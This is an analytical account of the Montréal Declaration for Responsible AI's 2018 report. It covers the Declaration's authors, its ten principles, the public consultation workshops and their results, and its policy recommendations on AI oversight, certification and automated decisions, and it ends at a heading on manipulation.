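# The 2018 report of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI and its policy recommendations

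## What the 2018 report is and where it came from

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence sets out ten ethical principles for AI. The Université de Montréal launched it on 4 December 2018, after a year of work that included a public consultation, mostly in Québec. With it the university published a long report, here called "the 2018 report", which covers the consultation's method and results and the public policies that the organisers recommended afterwards. This account is based on the project's June interim report (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018), the launch statement, and testimony to Canada's Parliament, not on the full report.

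On the Montréal Declaration's website the 2018 report has six parts, with these names (the fifth slightly shortened):

1. Co-construction approach and methodology
2. 2018 Overview of international recommendations for AI ethics
3. Summary report of recommendations from the winter co-construction workshops
4. Fall 2018 co-construction: Key activities
5. Summary report of online surveys and proposals received
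6. Priority projects and their recommendations for a responsible development of AI

The organisers use "co-construction" to mean drafting principles and policies with citizens, experts and interest groups. Part 6 contains the policy recommendations. Its "priority projects" are themes that cut across sectors such as health or employment. By June 2018 the organisers had announced three: digital literacy, diversity and inclusion, and social transition.

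The organisers meant the recommendations for governments, interest groups and researchers. Some would require a change in the law, while others would go to professional bodies, which could revise their codes of ethics. The organisers admit in the interim report that people too often forget reports of this kind as soon as they come out. They wanted the debate to move to the places where politicians and regulators make decisions, and they wanted a permanent institution to continue the work, since AI was changing too fast for any declaration to be final.

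### Why Montréal

By 2017 Montréal was a major centre of AI research. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, was a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and had revived the field. Joëlle Pineau and Doina Precup worked at McGill University. The city also had the university research institutes Mila and IVADO, and young companies such as Element AI and Imagia. The organisers give public funders part of the credit. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding body, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had played a leading part in building up Canadian AI, and CIFAR had paid for basic research during the field's "winter", when few others were interested.

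The organisers concluded from this position that a community that does the fundamental research also takes on ethical and social responsibilities. Bengio gave a more personal version of this argument in *The Montreal Declaration*, an article for The Conversation. Bengio wrote that most researchers had entered the field to understand intelligence, not to make products, but companies like Facebook and Google were now spending hundreds of millions of dollars to buy AI firms. Bengio's first worries were autonomous weapons and job losses. In Bengio's view, scientists could do little about market forces, but they were also citizens with expertise that the political debate needed.

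Bengio told a House of Commons committee on 30 April 2019 that Canada already had scientific leadership in AI and now had a chance at moral leadership, and he offered the Declaration as an example (*ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2019).

A strong local industry can also make people suspicious of a local code of ethics. At the same hearing, the Conservative member Peter Kent recalled a visit to Facebook's Washington office, where the company had suggested that it might stop investing in Montréal if Canada regulated more. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #145 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Bengio replies that the provincial and federal governments provide most of the money for the AI research centres, and that Facebook's contribution is small by comparison. That answers the worry about funding, but Pineau, who helped to write the Declaration, also directed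 Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal.

### The forum and the first draft

The project began publicly at the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which the Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec held at Montréal's Palais des congrès on 2 and 3 November 2017. About 400 people from AI, universities and government took part, according to Travers (2017), in *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI*. *Forum AI responsible* (2017), the Ville de Montréal's listing, includes cybersecurity, algorithmic accountability, privacy, healthcare and planning "intelligent cities" among the topics. The organisers wanted to open a space for public reflection, interest decision-makers and industry in the social questions, and make the case for working across disciplines.

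A committee of nine wrote the preliminary declaration that was presented at the close of the forum. Its members included Bengio, Pineau, the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the law professor Vincent Gautrais, the public health researcher Pascale Lehoux and the moral philosopher Peter Railton of the University of Michigan. The preamble starts from the idea that intelligence, natural or artificial, has no value in itself and is a tool that can bring people nearer to what they value or take them further from it.

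Seven values followed, each with a one-sentence principle. The development of AI should aim at the well-being of all sentient beings. It should favour human autonomy and keep the autonomy of computer systems under responsible control. It should promote justice and try to eliminate discrimination. It should protect privacy and give people access to their own data and to the kinds of information that an algorithm uses. To support knowledge, it should encourage critical thinking and protect people against propaganda and manipulation. To support democracy, it should encourage informed participation, cooperation and debate. Under the principle of responsibility, the people who develop AI should work against its risks.

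The committee deliberately kept the draft schematic and uncontroversial because it wanted the draft to start a discussion and the public to interpret and complete it. More than 500 people then took part in workshops during 2018. The June interim report, which Dilhac and the design professor Christophe Abrassart directed, covers the first phase of that consultation.

The final version came out on 4 December 2018. Bengio remembers about 500 people attending the launch at the Society for Arts and Technology, and the Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists the same venue. However, the notice from CIRANO, a Montréal research centre and partner in the project, lists the offices of the Caisse de dépôt et placement, Québec's public pension fund manager. Rémi Quirion, Québec's chief scientist, opened the event with Bengio. Mila declared its support the same day in *Official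 Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and invited all citizens to sign.

### Who wrote it and who backed it

Dilhac started the project and led the committee that developed the Declaration. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* lists Abrassart as responsible for the public deliberation, and Abrassart, Dilhac and Lehoux as jointly responsible for the analysis and recommendations. Nathalie Voarino, a doctoral candidate in bioethics, coordinated the scientific work. Bengio belonged to the scientific team of fourteen, most of whom were professors of philosophy, law, computer science or health. The team also consulted eighteen experts (two of them its own members), including specialists in cybersecurity, education and urban planning, and a patient coordinator from a centre for partnership with patients.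 Lise Gauvin, the dean of the university's School of Public Health, was responsible for evaluating the process and its impact.

The university was the initiator throughout. The Fonds de recherche du Québec supported it within the province and CIFAR in the rest of Canada.

### The ten principles

In shortened form, the principles of December 2018 are:

- Well-being: AI must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow.
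- Respect for autonomy: AI must respect people's autonomy and aim to increase their control over their lives and surroundings.
- Protection of privacy and intimacy: AI and data-gathering systems must not intrude on either.
- Solidarity: AI must be compatible with the bonds among people and generations.
- Democratic participation: AI must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and subject to democratic scrutiny, debate and control.
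- Equity: AI must contribute to a just and equitable society.
- Diversity inclusion: AI must be compatible with social and cultural diversity and must not narrow people's choice of lifestyles or experiences.
- Prudence: everyone involved in developing AI must try to anticipate its harmful consequences and take measures to avoid them.
- Responsibility: AI must not lessen the responsibility of human beings for decisions.
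- Sustainable development: AI must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability.

Five of the seven original values are still recognisable: well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy and responsibility. Justice has become two principles, equity and diversity inclusion. Solidarity, prudence and sustainable development are new, and knowledge is no longer a separate principle.

Much of this already appeared in the June interim report, where the organisers suggest splitting justice in this way, based on workshop participants' discussions, and raise prudence and the environment as possible additions. They also suggest a principle of transparency, which did not make the final ten, though the demand that AI be intelligible and justifiable largely overlaps with it. Bengio told the parliamentary committee that feedback from ordinary people had changed the text. The resemblance between the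 June candidates and the December list supports that, at least for the headings. Solidarity is harder to trace because it is not among the candidates in the interim report's summary. Dilhac later singled it out as the principle that other documents of this kind lacked.

The principles are not listed in order of importance. From the beginning, the organisers rejected a ranking of values because they thought no fixed scale could settle a conflict such as the one between public safety through facial recognition and individual liberty. Dilhac explained how the principles should work instead to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 2 May 2019 (*Evidence*, 2019). He said that privacy is in general a matter of human dignity, but that it may count for less in medicine only if the use of the data helps to improve patients' health, which is a matter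 of well-being, and each person consents, which is a matter of autonomy. One principle therefore gives way only when conditions set by other principles are met, and the result will differ between a hospital and a bank.

The Declaration is not binding. Dilhac compared it to the Helsinki declaration on bioethics, which also has no legal force of its own. It was meant to guide people who write industrial standards, regulations and laws. A company that signs and then ignores the principles has broken a public commitment but faces no further consequence under the Declaration itself.

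### Eight recommendations or thirty-five

Sources differ on the number of policy recommendations. The university's launch statement lists eight broad ones, ranging from an independent organisation for citizen scrutiny of AI to a strategy for AI's environmental footprint. Five months later, Dilhac testified that there were 10 principles, 60 subprinciples and 35 public policy recommendations.

Both figures probably refer to the same body of proposals, with the eight as headline policies and the 35 as more specific measures. The breadth of the eight supports this reading, but Dilhac gave no breakdown. He also described the 35 as part of the Declaration, whereas on the project's website the recommendations are in Part 6 of the report.

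### Objections to the whole exercise

The interim report begins with objections the organisers met early on. People asked what a declaration could change, who was writing it, whether it was a rather vain exercise for academics, and whether there were already too many manifestos on AI ethics. Some critics saw the attempt to regulate AI through principles as an endorsement of AI and of a technocratic view of society, and thought the effort would be better spent on criticism. Others doubted that public institutions had the capacity or the will to regulate such profitable technologies.

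The organisers reply that none of these is a bad question and that the distrust has good historical precedents. But they think deploring the effects of AI will neither stop nor divert innovation, and that democratic deliberation is how a society keeps control. They ask the critics to take part, or at least not to undermine the attempt.

This seems an incomplete answer to the charge of endorsement, because an invitation to steer a system offers little to someone who believes it should not exist. The organisers do leave some room for refusal elsewhere in the interim report, where they discuss Melody, a medical chatbot that diagnoses users from the symptoms they describe. They argue that even if such a chatbot were more accurate than a doctor, society could still decide to put its money into training doctors and improving access to public healthcare.

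The 2018 report partly accepts the complaint that there are too many AI manifestos. It mentions the 23 Asilomar principles, which more than 1,200 researchers had signed in 2017, and several later reports from engineers, the French government's Villani mission and the British House of Lords. It also shares a concern of the European Group on Ethics, which advises the president of the European Commission, about "ethics shopping", where organisations move ethically problematic work to the parts of the world with the laxest standards. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, who testified alongside Dilhac, suggested that the world might be near "peak principles". He considered such statements valuable, but thought that the work now lay in translating them into specific situations.

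Ben Wagner of the Vienna University of Economics, who had written an article on ethics as an escape from regulation, was more favourable. Wagner told the committee that many ethical frameworks have no clear institutions behind them, but explicitly exempted the Montréal Declaration from that criticism. Wagner's tests for a serious framework include external participation, external oversight and transparent decision-making. Wagner did not apply them to the Declaration one by one, so the exemption is a well-informed critic's opinion rather than an assessment.

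The organisers were most concerned to answer the charge that their work was an academic exercise, and they had reason to be, since most of the team were professors. In their defence, they point to the public consultation. Others had involved the public before, particularly in France, but the organisers claim a larger scale and a distinctive method, in which participants discuss short stories about the near future. Dilhac gave Parliament three reasons for consulting citizens: AI affects everyone, so everyone should have a say; experts alone cannot settle dilemmas about values in a diverse society; and the public will not trust the people behind AI unless it has had a part in the conversation, though taking part does not guarantee trust. He added that companies should stop wanting to write the ethical principles in place of citizens and experts. The strength of the organisers' defence depends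 on who came to the workshops and what they were able to do there.

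## How the public was consulted and what the workshops found

The main consultation ran from February to May 2018 and took two forms. "Citizen cafés" lasted three hours, met in public libraries and were open to anyone. Two larger workshops lasted a full day, one at the Society for Arts and Technology in Montréal on 13 March and the other at the Musée de la civilisation in Québec City on 6 April. At both, people sat in small groups, each with a facilitator and a short story about AI in 2025. The organisers call each group a "table" and count their results in tables rather than people.

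### A workshop step by step

According to the typical timetables in the interim report of Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, a café session opened with coffee, followed by a half-hour introduction to AI, its ethical problems and the preliminary declaration. Participants received a booklet with the seven principles, a glossary and examples of measures they could propose.

Each table then read its story. Participants wrote the ethical issues they saw in it on sticky notes, related them to the principles and discussed them. The table chose two or three issues as priorities for 2025, then asked what Québec should put in place between 2018 and 2020 to be ready for them. Finally, participants wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper, the *Gazette de l'IA responsable*, announcing one of their measures in 2020. The organisers hoped this would make people think about how long such a measure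 takes and who has to carry it out. At the end of the session, all the tables reported to one another.

At a café, tables of six to ten people had two hours to work. The full-day workshops set aside ninety minutes for the issues alone, an hour for comparing them across tables, and more than two hours after lunch for recommendations. The workshops also drew different kinds of participants. The interim report describes one table of each kind in detail, and each counts as one table in the results. The library table had eight local residents, while the full-day table, on the future of work, had nearly ten researchers and other specialists and one ordinary citizen, who had already been to a library café.

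### The scenarios

The organisers wrote eighteen scenarios across five sectors: health, education, work, the "smart city", and justice and policing. Each combined a problem in the sector with a person's experience, an AI system and the data it learned from. In one, Olivier hears that one of his 126 "digital twins", people with a similar health profile, has depression, and the health ministry's algorithm advises him to work less. In another, a judge must decide whether to put a hacker on probation when an algorithm predicts an 80% chance of reoffending but has no data on a new rehabilitation programme.

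The method comes from strategic foresight, in which planners imagine several possible futures and then ask what to do now. The organisers also wanted to avoid habitual ways of framing a problem. Their example is the self-driving car, which people often discuss as a version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom a runaway tram should kill. MIT's Moral Machine website frames self-driving cars this way.

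The stories let participants raise issues that no principle covered, but they also framed the discussion. In nearly all of the eighteen, the AI is already in use or about to arrive, which naturally leads to the question of how to live with it. Some participants did question whether AI was desirable at all, but they had to go against the story's premise to do so.

In *Responsible AI*, Jennifer Raso (2024), a law professor at McGill, makes a related criticism of the Declaration's text. She argues that it treats the harms of AI as future risks and so separates them from the harm that algorithmic systems have already done. The same could be said of the stories, which all take place in 2025. The organisers could have used real cases, since they write that decision algorithms took off in the 1950s, particularly in medicine. A real case might have taught participants more about how such systems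 fail, though it would have left them less room to invent.

### The self-driving car table

The library table described in the interim report discussed self-driving cars. It probably met at Mordecai-Richler library on 10 March, because the organisers credit one of its proposals to that session. Its eight members were interested in new technology and also walked and cycled with their families.

In their story, part of Montréal gives priority to self-driving cars. The cars travel at 25 km/h on most streets but at 50 km/h on some main roads at rush hour, behind barriers that keep pedestrians out. Cyclists protest the loss of the street by throwing themselves in front of the cars, knowing that the "altruistic" setting will protect them. In the full version, a man secretly changes his partner's car to a "selfish" setting out of love, and the car badly injures a protester.

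The sticky notes covered a lot of ground. Who is responsible for the accident? Could someone hack a whole fleet? Will the roads be laid out differently in poor and rich neighbourhoods? Is there any room left for spontaneity? After about 45 minutes the participants voted with coloured stickers and settled on these priorities:

- Security: a centralised system keeps traffic flowing but is easier to hack.
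- Justice: cars might have better settings for some social classes, with "VIP" settings for the rich.
- Well-being and autonomy: people might lose spontaneity and freedom of movement, and the system would know where they were.

Participants at the table had added security as a principle because it was not among the seven. The list did not include responsibility for the accident, the usual subject of debates about self-driving cars.

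The group then made six proposals, of which the interim report describes three. One was training in "collective vigilance", comparable to a driving licence. Another was a committee of members from different groups, with the power to decide, to deal democratically with accidents and injustices. The third was a review of the city's urban plan during the transition. On the front page, dated 13 March 2020, Québec's public libraries launch a course in "autonomous mobility", which covers sharing the street, the rules, the cars' settings and how to get involved in the city's decision-making committee.

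The organisers see this as a progression of ideas, and the group did move from discussing crashes to discussing fairness in the city. The outcome can also be read less favourably, because a dispute about who gets to use the street ended with a course for residents, and the committee with real power became one topic in that course. The setting may also have influenced the choice of libraries, since the group was meeting in one and the organisers write that public libraries will very probably have a key role in responsible AI.

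### Conditions for good deliberation

The organisers expected two standard objections to consulting the public: that people are too ignorant to judge technical questions, and that demagogues can exploit their prejudices. They replied that groups can overcome individual biases under four conditions.

The first condition is diversity. A group should be as mixed as possible in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin, because each person brings a different view of the problem. The second is good information, without which a group may only amplify its members' errors. The third is moderation, because people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and groups tend to become more extreme as they talk. To counter this, the organisers used facilitators and proposed introducing unexpected events into the scenarios. The last is repetition. Very large groups cannot meet these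 conditions, so the organisers held many small ones.

To support this, they appeal to the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. The theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy grows with the size of the group.

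Take three voters who are each right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are, which gives

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If each of three voters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With nine such voters, the figure rises to 73.3%. But if each of three voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers the figure further.

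The organisers use this second half of the theorem to argue against simply polling a large public, since nobody can ensure that everyone in it is competent. They say discussion can raise people's competence. They admit that it also breaks the theorem's independence condition, and propose to compensate by repeating the sessions.

Giving up independent voting for discussion can be worthwhile. If discussion leads all three voters to the same opinion, the majority is right as often as that opinion is. Discussion then beats independent voting only if it raises each voter's accuracy from 60% to above 64.8%, which is how often a majority of three independent voters would be right. It may do so, but the organisers do not report measuring whether participants judged better afterwards.

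Repeating the exercise at many tables protects against error less than it seems to, because the tables worked on eighteen different stories. They also shared an introduction and a booklet, so a mistake in either could mislead many of them at once. By comparison, if 45 tables voted independently on one question, and each was right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 91% of the time.

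The larger difficulty is that Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether hackers could take over a fleet of cars is such a question, but how cyclists and cars should share a street may not be. The organisers write that one cannot hope for unique and definitive solutions to such dilemmas. The theorem therefore supports only a small part of what the workshops did.

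The interim report contains some evidence for the value of diversity, and the case for it does not depend on the theorem. Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran shorter and freer discussions outside the libraries. At the Maison d'Haïti on 25 April, secondary-school pupils and retired people from the Saint-Michel neighbourhood discussed a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as a relationship between people, with its "touch of love", which no other group given that scenario had raised.

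### What the tables chose

The organisers analysed 45 tables from the winter phase. The figures below are the number of tables at which a priority issue fell under each principle.

| Principle | Education (9 tables) | Justice and policing (8) | Work (5) | Health (12) | Smart city (11) | All (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
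| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Justice | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

The row for justice contains an error in the original: the sector figures add up to 23, not 21.

For participants discussing the courts, responsibility meant that a human should make the final decision and that someone should answer for mistakes. Participants took autonomy to mean being free to go against an AI's suggestion, or not to use AI at all, without becoming a social outcast for refusing it. Participants at the health tables worried that companies would get patients' data and that old data would be used for new purposes. Across the sectors, most participants thought AI should remain a tool and a person should make the final decision.

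Each table chose two or three issues, which the organisers then classified, often under several principles, so the totals are not votes for principles. The average table appears under about three and a half principles. The totals also depend on how many tables each sector had. If the five sectors count equally, responsibility still comes first, at 64%, but justice rises from joint fifth to second, at 57%. (If the mistake is in the education figure, which should then be 4, justice comes third.) All five tables on work made justice a priority, but health had more than twice as many tables.

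### How the discussions suggested new principles

The organisers also looked for themes that came up in several sectors but that the seven principles did not cover well. One participant complained that people forget the environment, and mentioned the energy and space that data storage uses. Participants used "justice" to mean both avoiding discrimination and sharing the benefits of AI, so the organisers suggested splitting it. The theme of prudence grew out of remarks about trust, reliability and security. One person feared that, because an algorithm seems scientific, people would forget it can be wrong. The car table's worry about hacking also relates to prudence.

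Transparency came from the demand to know which criteria had led to a decision. Twice, though, participants warned that openness could help hackers.

The new principles came from the discussions, but it is unknown how many people wanted each one, because the organisers give no counts for these themes. They say they picked the themes that seemed most relevant. The environmental theme is perhaps the best evidence that participants had influence, because the organisers admit that their scenarios had barely touched on the environment.

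### The 190 proposals

Participants at the 45 tables adopted 190 proposals by consensus. Legal measures came up at 34 tables, training at 29, and institutions or other bodies to oversee AI at 26. Ways of evaluating AI came up at 18 tables, codes of ethics or conduct at 15, public participation at 13 and research programmes at 9. Participants at a few tables proposed digital tools, internal company rules, incentives or general public policies.

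The organisers' own figures show that eleven tables proposed no legal measure and that only one of the nine education tables proposed an oversight body. Yet the organisers write that *all* the tables, whatever the sector, agreed on laws, training for everyone and independent bodies. They may have meant all the sectors, since each of the three ideas came up at least once in every sector. Déclaration de Montréal's *Les délibérations en un coup d'œil* (2018), a seven-page summary for the public, repeats the claim about all the tables, although its own chart shows that no type of measure came up at all 45.

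The corrected result still shows fairly strong agreement. Three-quarters of the tables wanted legal measures, and the three leading categories make up about 60% of all the proposals. But the participants' booklet had listed types of measures with examples, which may explain some of this agreement.

### The online survey and written briefs

People could also answer a 35-question online survey in French or English, and just over 80 had done so by June. Nearly all respondents agreed that an autonomous weapon should not kill a human being, that society should resist the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, and that people should know who receives their data. Most feared that profit would drive AI, but others thought private companies were the best guarantee that AI would stay independent of political programmes.

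Fifteen individuals and organisations, including Québec's information and privacy commission and its order of engineers, sent written briefs or recommendations. Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine warned in their brief that the Declaration could become a technocratic exercise rather than a truly democratic one. The organisers mentioned this criticism in the interim report and published the briefs on their website.

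### Who took part

The number of participants is usually put at more than 500, but their makeup is much less clear. The interim report's chart of participants by sex covers only 227 people, 122 of one sex and 105 of the other. The organisers write that a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34. They had recruited partly through university faculties and research networks, and some sessions took place in university courses. The Montréal Declaration also lists a winter school in February with about thirty students.

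This is a weakness by the organisers' own first condition, which called for groups mixed in social background and ethnic origin. They publish no figures on ethnic origin or income. The near balance of men and women is a success, but it covers only one part of the diversity they had asked for.

The total number of participants, reported as "more than 500", is also hard to check. At six to ten people each, 45 tables would seat between 270 and 450, so the total probably includes larger tables or events outside the 45. The Montréal Declaration's website gives the figure for three months of consultation in 15 public places, while Dilhac gave it for over 20 events in eight months, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Both can be right because "more than 500" is not an exact count.

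Raso calls the consultations "distinctly opaque" and asks who exactly took part, what information they received and how far they could dissent. The interim report provides some of this information. It lists about 200 participants who agreed to be named, and includes the timetables, summaries of all the scenarios and the accounts of two tables. The list includes at least four of the nine people who wrote the preliminary declaration: Dilhac, Guillaume Chicoisne, Martin Gibert and Pascale Lehoux. The organisers wanted experts to join as ordinary citizens, to reduce their authority over the others, but it seems doubtful that the project's co-director could be an ordinary member of a table.

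Raso's question about dissent is harder to answer, because the organisers counted only what a table had agreed on, so a minority view could disappear. The survey's split over private business has no equivalent in the workshop figures. The ethicists' tasks included telling participants which arguments were "known" to be wrong or biased, and why, which is reasonable for factual arguments but risky when the disagreement is about values. After the workshops, expert committees developed the proposals further. The organisers promised that these committees would stay faithful to what participants had said, but the interim report describes no vote by participants on the drafts. Radical ideas still got through. Some participants proposed a moratorium, and one table wanted to nationalise AI and make computer scientists civil servants.

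Raso also points out that the team had no experts in race, disability, media studies or science and technology studies, fields with a long record of criticising technology, and suggests that this composition allowed it to avoid conflict. The organisers did take their idea of a "hybrid forum" of experts and citizens from Michel Callon and colleagues, who study the sociology of science and technology, but this did not put such critics on the team. Raso also cites a 2020 article by Jonathan Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin, who argue that the Declaration neutralises criticism by defining in advance the problems it sets out to solve. The workshops did start from seven principles and eighteen stories that the organisers had written, but participants changed the list of principles, which suggests that their criticism had some effect.

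### The autumn sessions

In June the organisers announced a second phase on subjects the winter scenarios had neglected: the environment, democracy and media propaganda, security, arts and culture, and the use of algorithms to predict court decisions. Less is known about the sessions in this phase. The list on the Montréal Declaration website includes a discussion on 25 September with professionals from publishing, music, film and other arts, a workshop at the Canadian embassy's cultural centre in Paris on 9 October, and a retreat on 17 October where about 50 elected officials and employees of different unions discussed the transformation of work. Dilhac also mentioned Brussels.

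By autumn, the participants had changed. The list includes no library cafés after April, and the autumn events in Québec brought together organised groups with a stake in the outcome. Such groups know their own sector well, and the artists and unions could describe effects on their work that a mixed group might miss. But they cannot make up for the gaps in the winter sample, and the list has no separate session on the environment or on democracy and the media.

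## Recommendations on algorithmic governance and democracy

Four of the eight headline recommendations concern algorithmic governance (the rules and institutions that oversee automated decisions) and the political and international effects of AI. The organisers called for an independent organisation to scrutinise AI, a policy on audits and certificates, protection of democracy against manipulation, and a "non-predatory" model of international development. Their launch statement gave each of these one sentence and did not say who should act.

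### An organisation to scrutinise AI

The organisers wanted a dedicated body to study the uses and social impacts of digital technology and AI. The heading refers to independent citizen scrutiny and consultation, but the sentence under it mentions neither citizens nor consultation. The companies that build AI know far more about it than the people it affects do, and participants were not sure that governments would correct this imbalance. At the smart-city tables, they questioned whether public authorities were independent in matters of AI.

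A government would probably have to create the organisation, at least if it was to inspect companies' systems, because inspection requires legal power. The main ambiguity in the wording is whether the organisation should have that power, since both a research institute and a regulator that can issue orders would fit the description. It is also unclear who would pay for the organisation and how it would stay independent of its funders.

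Some workshop participants had wanted a stronger body. The interim report of Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable describes a group in Québec City that discussed a smart refrigerator and proposed an independent data authority. Citizens could go to it for collective legal action when a company misused their data. It could also run a public website where users discussed the benefits and drawbacks of AI devices, so that companies would regulate themselves to protect their image. That pressure might work on a refrigerator maker, since households can decide not to buy one, but it would be much weaker against a system that a court or an employer has chosen.

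The other model for connected devices was a board like the Régie du logement, Québec's rental housing tribunal. It would set device prices and certify that the data belonged to the user, who could then refuse, without penalty, to share them with the manufacturer or an insurer. Participants elsewhere suggested an ombudsman, a ministry of data ethics and a telephone line for people discriminated against by connected devices.

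Québec was planning an observatory on the societal impacts of AI months before the Declaration's launch, so the recommendation cannot have caused it. In March 2018, nearly a hundred people met in Montréal to discuss the observatory's mandate, funding and governance, according to the Government of Québec's *Quebec lays the groundwork for a world observatory on the social impacts* (2018). Québec's research funds and the Université de Montréal held that workshop as a follow-up to the 2017 forum, and the government's notice describes it as building on the drafting of the Declaration. The funds and Rémi Quirion, the chief scientist, issued the call for proposals in May. Université Laval's *L'Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2018) announced the observatory on 3 December, the day before the Declaration's launch. It had $7.5 million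 over five years from the research funds, and nearly 160 researchers were to take part.

There is better evidence that the Declaration influenced the observatory's work. Its director, Lyse Langlois, told Université Laval (2018) that the text would guide the observatory's thinking and research. Langlois was also on the Declaration's steering committee (CIRANO, 2018). Members of the observatory, now known as OBVIA, later designed a questionnaire based on the ten principles to help AI professionals and policymakers think through ethical problems. The Declaration and the observatory shared people and a funder, and the recommendation largely endorsed a plan that was already under way.

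The observatory was also weaker than what those participants had proposed. Its mandate was to study the effects of AI, propose solutions and inform decisions, and the announcement mentions no power to investigate or punish anyone. Its governance was to include stakeholders with advanced expertise in making or using digital technology, which is quite different from scrutiny by citizens.

### Audits and certificates

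The organisers also recommended a coherent policy for auditing and certifying AI systems. In an audit, someone checks a system or a company's records against a set of criteria and reports the results, good or bad. A certificate states that a system has met a standard, and a hospital or patient can rely on it without reading the underlying report. Certification normally requires some kind of audit first, but many audits do not lead to a certificate, and an audit can take place long after a system enters use.

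Participants proposed both audits and certification. One table in Montréal wanted an independent auditor to examine the accounts and check that the benefits of AI were shared fairly, which would not involve certifying a product. Participants at the health tables mostly wanted certificates. Evaluation schemes came up at 8 of the 12 health tables, more than in any other sector.

Under the health proposals, the government or independent bodies with members from different groups would certify medical algorithms and robots, mainly those of private companies. The certificates would have several levels, and the criteria would include transparency, security and whether the tool suited its purpose. Researchers would work out the details. One discussion group, which considered robots that help older people at home, wanted the robots certified before use.

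The organisers cite a British precedent from the National Health Service, which had recently created a library of trustworthy health apps and could remove any that did not offer enough guarantees. They point out that removal would have severe commercial consequences for the company, so a public body can put pressure on a developer without fining it.

Neither the interim report nor the recommendation settles who should be held responsible when a certified system fails. In the interim report, the organisers imagine that Melody, the medical chatbot, gives a wrong diagnosis and that the user follows its advice and becomes seriously ill. They write that it is very easy to say who is responsible when the doctor is human, but that with Melody it might be the developer or the company that profits from it. They also ask whether the certifying body should take the blame and the legal penalty if the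 product had a certificate.

A certifier with no liability risks little by approving a weak product, especially if the developer is paying for the certificate. But if the certifier had all the liability, it might refuse anything new, and developers could use the certificate to avoid responsibility. It seems more sensible to divide the liability, making the certifier liable for a careless examination and the company for faults it hid or introduced later.

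Faults that appear after certification matter a good deal with AI, because a company can retrain or update a certified system. Participants wanted oversight that could adapt to the pace of development and allow regular checks, which suggests repeated audits and certificates that expire. One participant was more interested in finding binding ways to make sure nothing went wrong than in knowing whom to sue.

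The recommendation leaves all of this undecided, along with which systems would need a certificate and whether certification would be compulsory. Carrying it out would also require more than one government. Québec runs its own health system, but the federal health department licenses medical devices, including some software.

The clearest case of influence on a regulator is in finance. In November 2021 the Autorité des marchés financiers, Québec's financial regulator, published a report recommending how to use AI responsibly in finance. According to the Montréal Declaration's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration*, the report was based on two years of work with Dilhac and his team at Algora Lab. OBVIA was a partner. The organisers wrote this list and have an interest in showing results, but a two-year collaboration with a regulator is much stronger evidence of influence than similar wording.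 The report still only gave advice and did not create a certification scheme.

In March 2022, the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal, a large teaching hospital, launched a guide for developers and users of medical AI that was also based on the Declaration's principles. The guide can help conscientious developers, but it is not the kind of test participants had wanted, which careless developers could fail.

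### Judges, open code and automated decisions

None of the eight main recommendations mentions the courts, though participants discussed them at length. Seven of the eight discussion tables on justice and policing proposed legal measures. Participants wanted companies and public bodies that collect crime data to be open about it, and they wanted intelligible explanations of algorithmic decisions. Several tables proposed that AI used in the justice system have open code under a free licence, and some would have extended this to the whole public sector.

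Open code would let a defence lawyer's expert look for errors, but it would not be enough for a system that learns from past cases, because much of what such a system does depends on its training data. In the scenario about the hacker's probation, the algorithm had no data on a new rehabilitation programme, and someone reading only the code might never notice. Participants at a table on recruitment came closer to what is needed by asking for the variables, data and parameters, along with an explanation in ordinary language.

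A table in Québec City that discussed the hacker's case agreed that defendants must always have the right to appeal a computer's decision to a human judge. The computer could still decide first, and a defendant without the money or confidence to appeal would be left with its decision. A table in Montréal that discussed preventive arrest went further. Its members thought that AI should have no right to judge human behaviour and that every final decision should involve a human.

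Canada and Québec have since adopted rules that resemble these proposals, though neither set was written for judges. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires departments to assess the impact of an automated system before using it. At the higher impact levels, a human must make the final decision. Québec reformed its privacy law in 2021, and since September 2023 organisations there have had to tell people when a decision about them is exclusively automated. On request, organisations must explain the main reasons and factors behind the decision. They must also let the person present their case to an employee who can review it.

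The word "exclusively" seriously limits the Québec rule. The rule does not apply when an algorithm only advises an official, even if the official nearly always follows the advice. It also would not cover the judge in the hacker scenario. The federal directive is better on this point because it also covers systems that assist a human decision-maker.

These rules probably reflect shared concerns more than the Declaration's influence. The federal directive took effect four months after the launch, too soon to have originated in the recommendations. Québec's rule was more likely modelled on European data protection law, under which a similar right to human review had applied since May 2018.

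### Manipulation and political profiling

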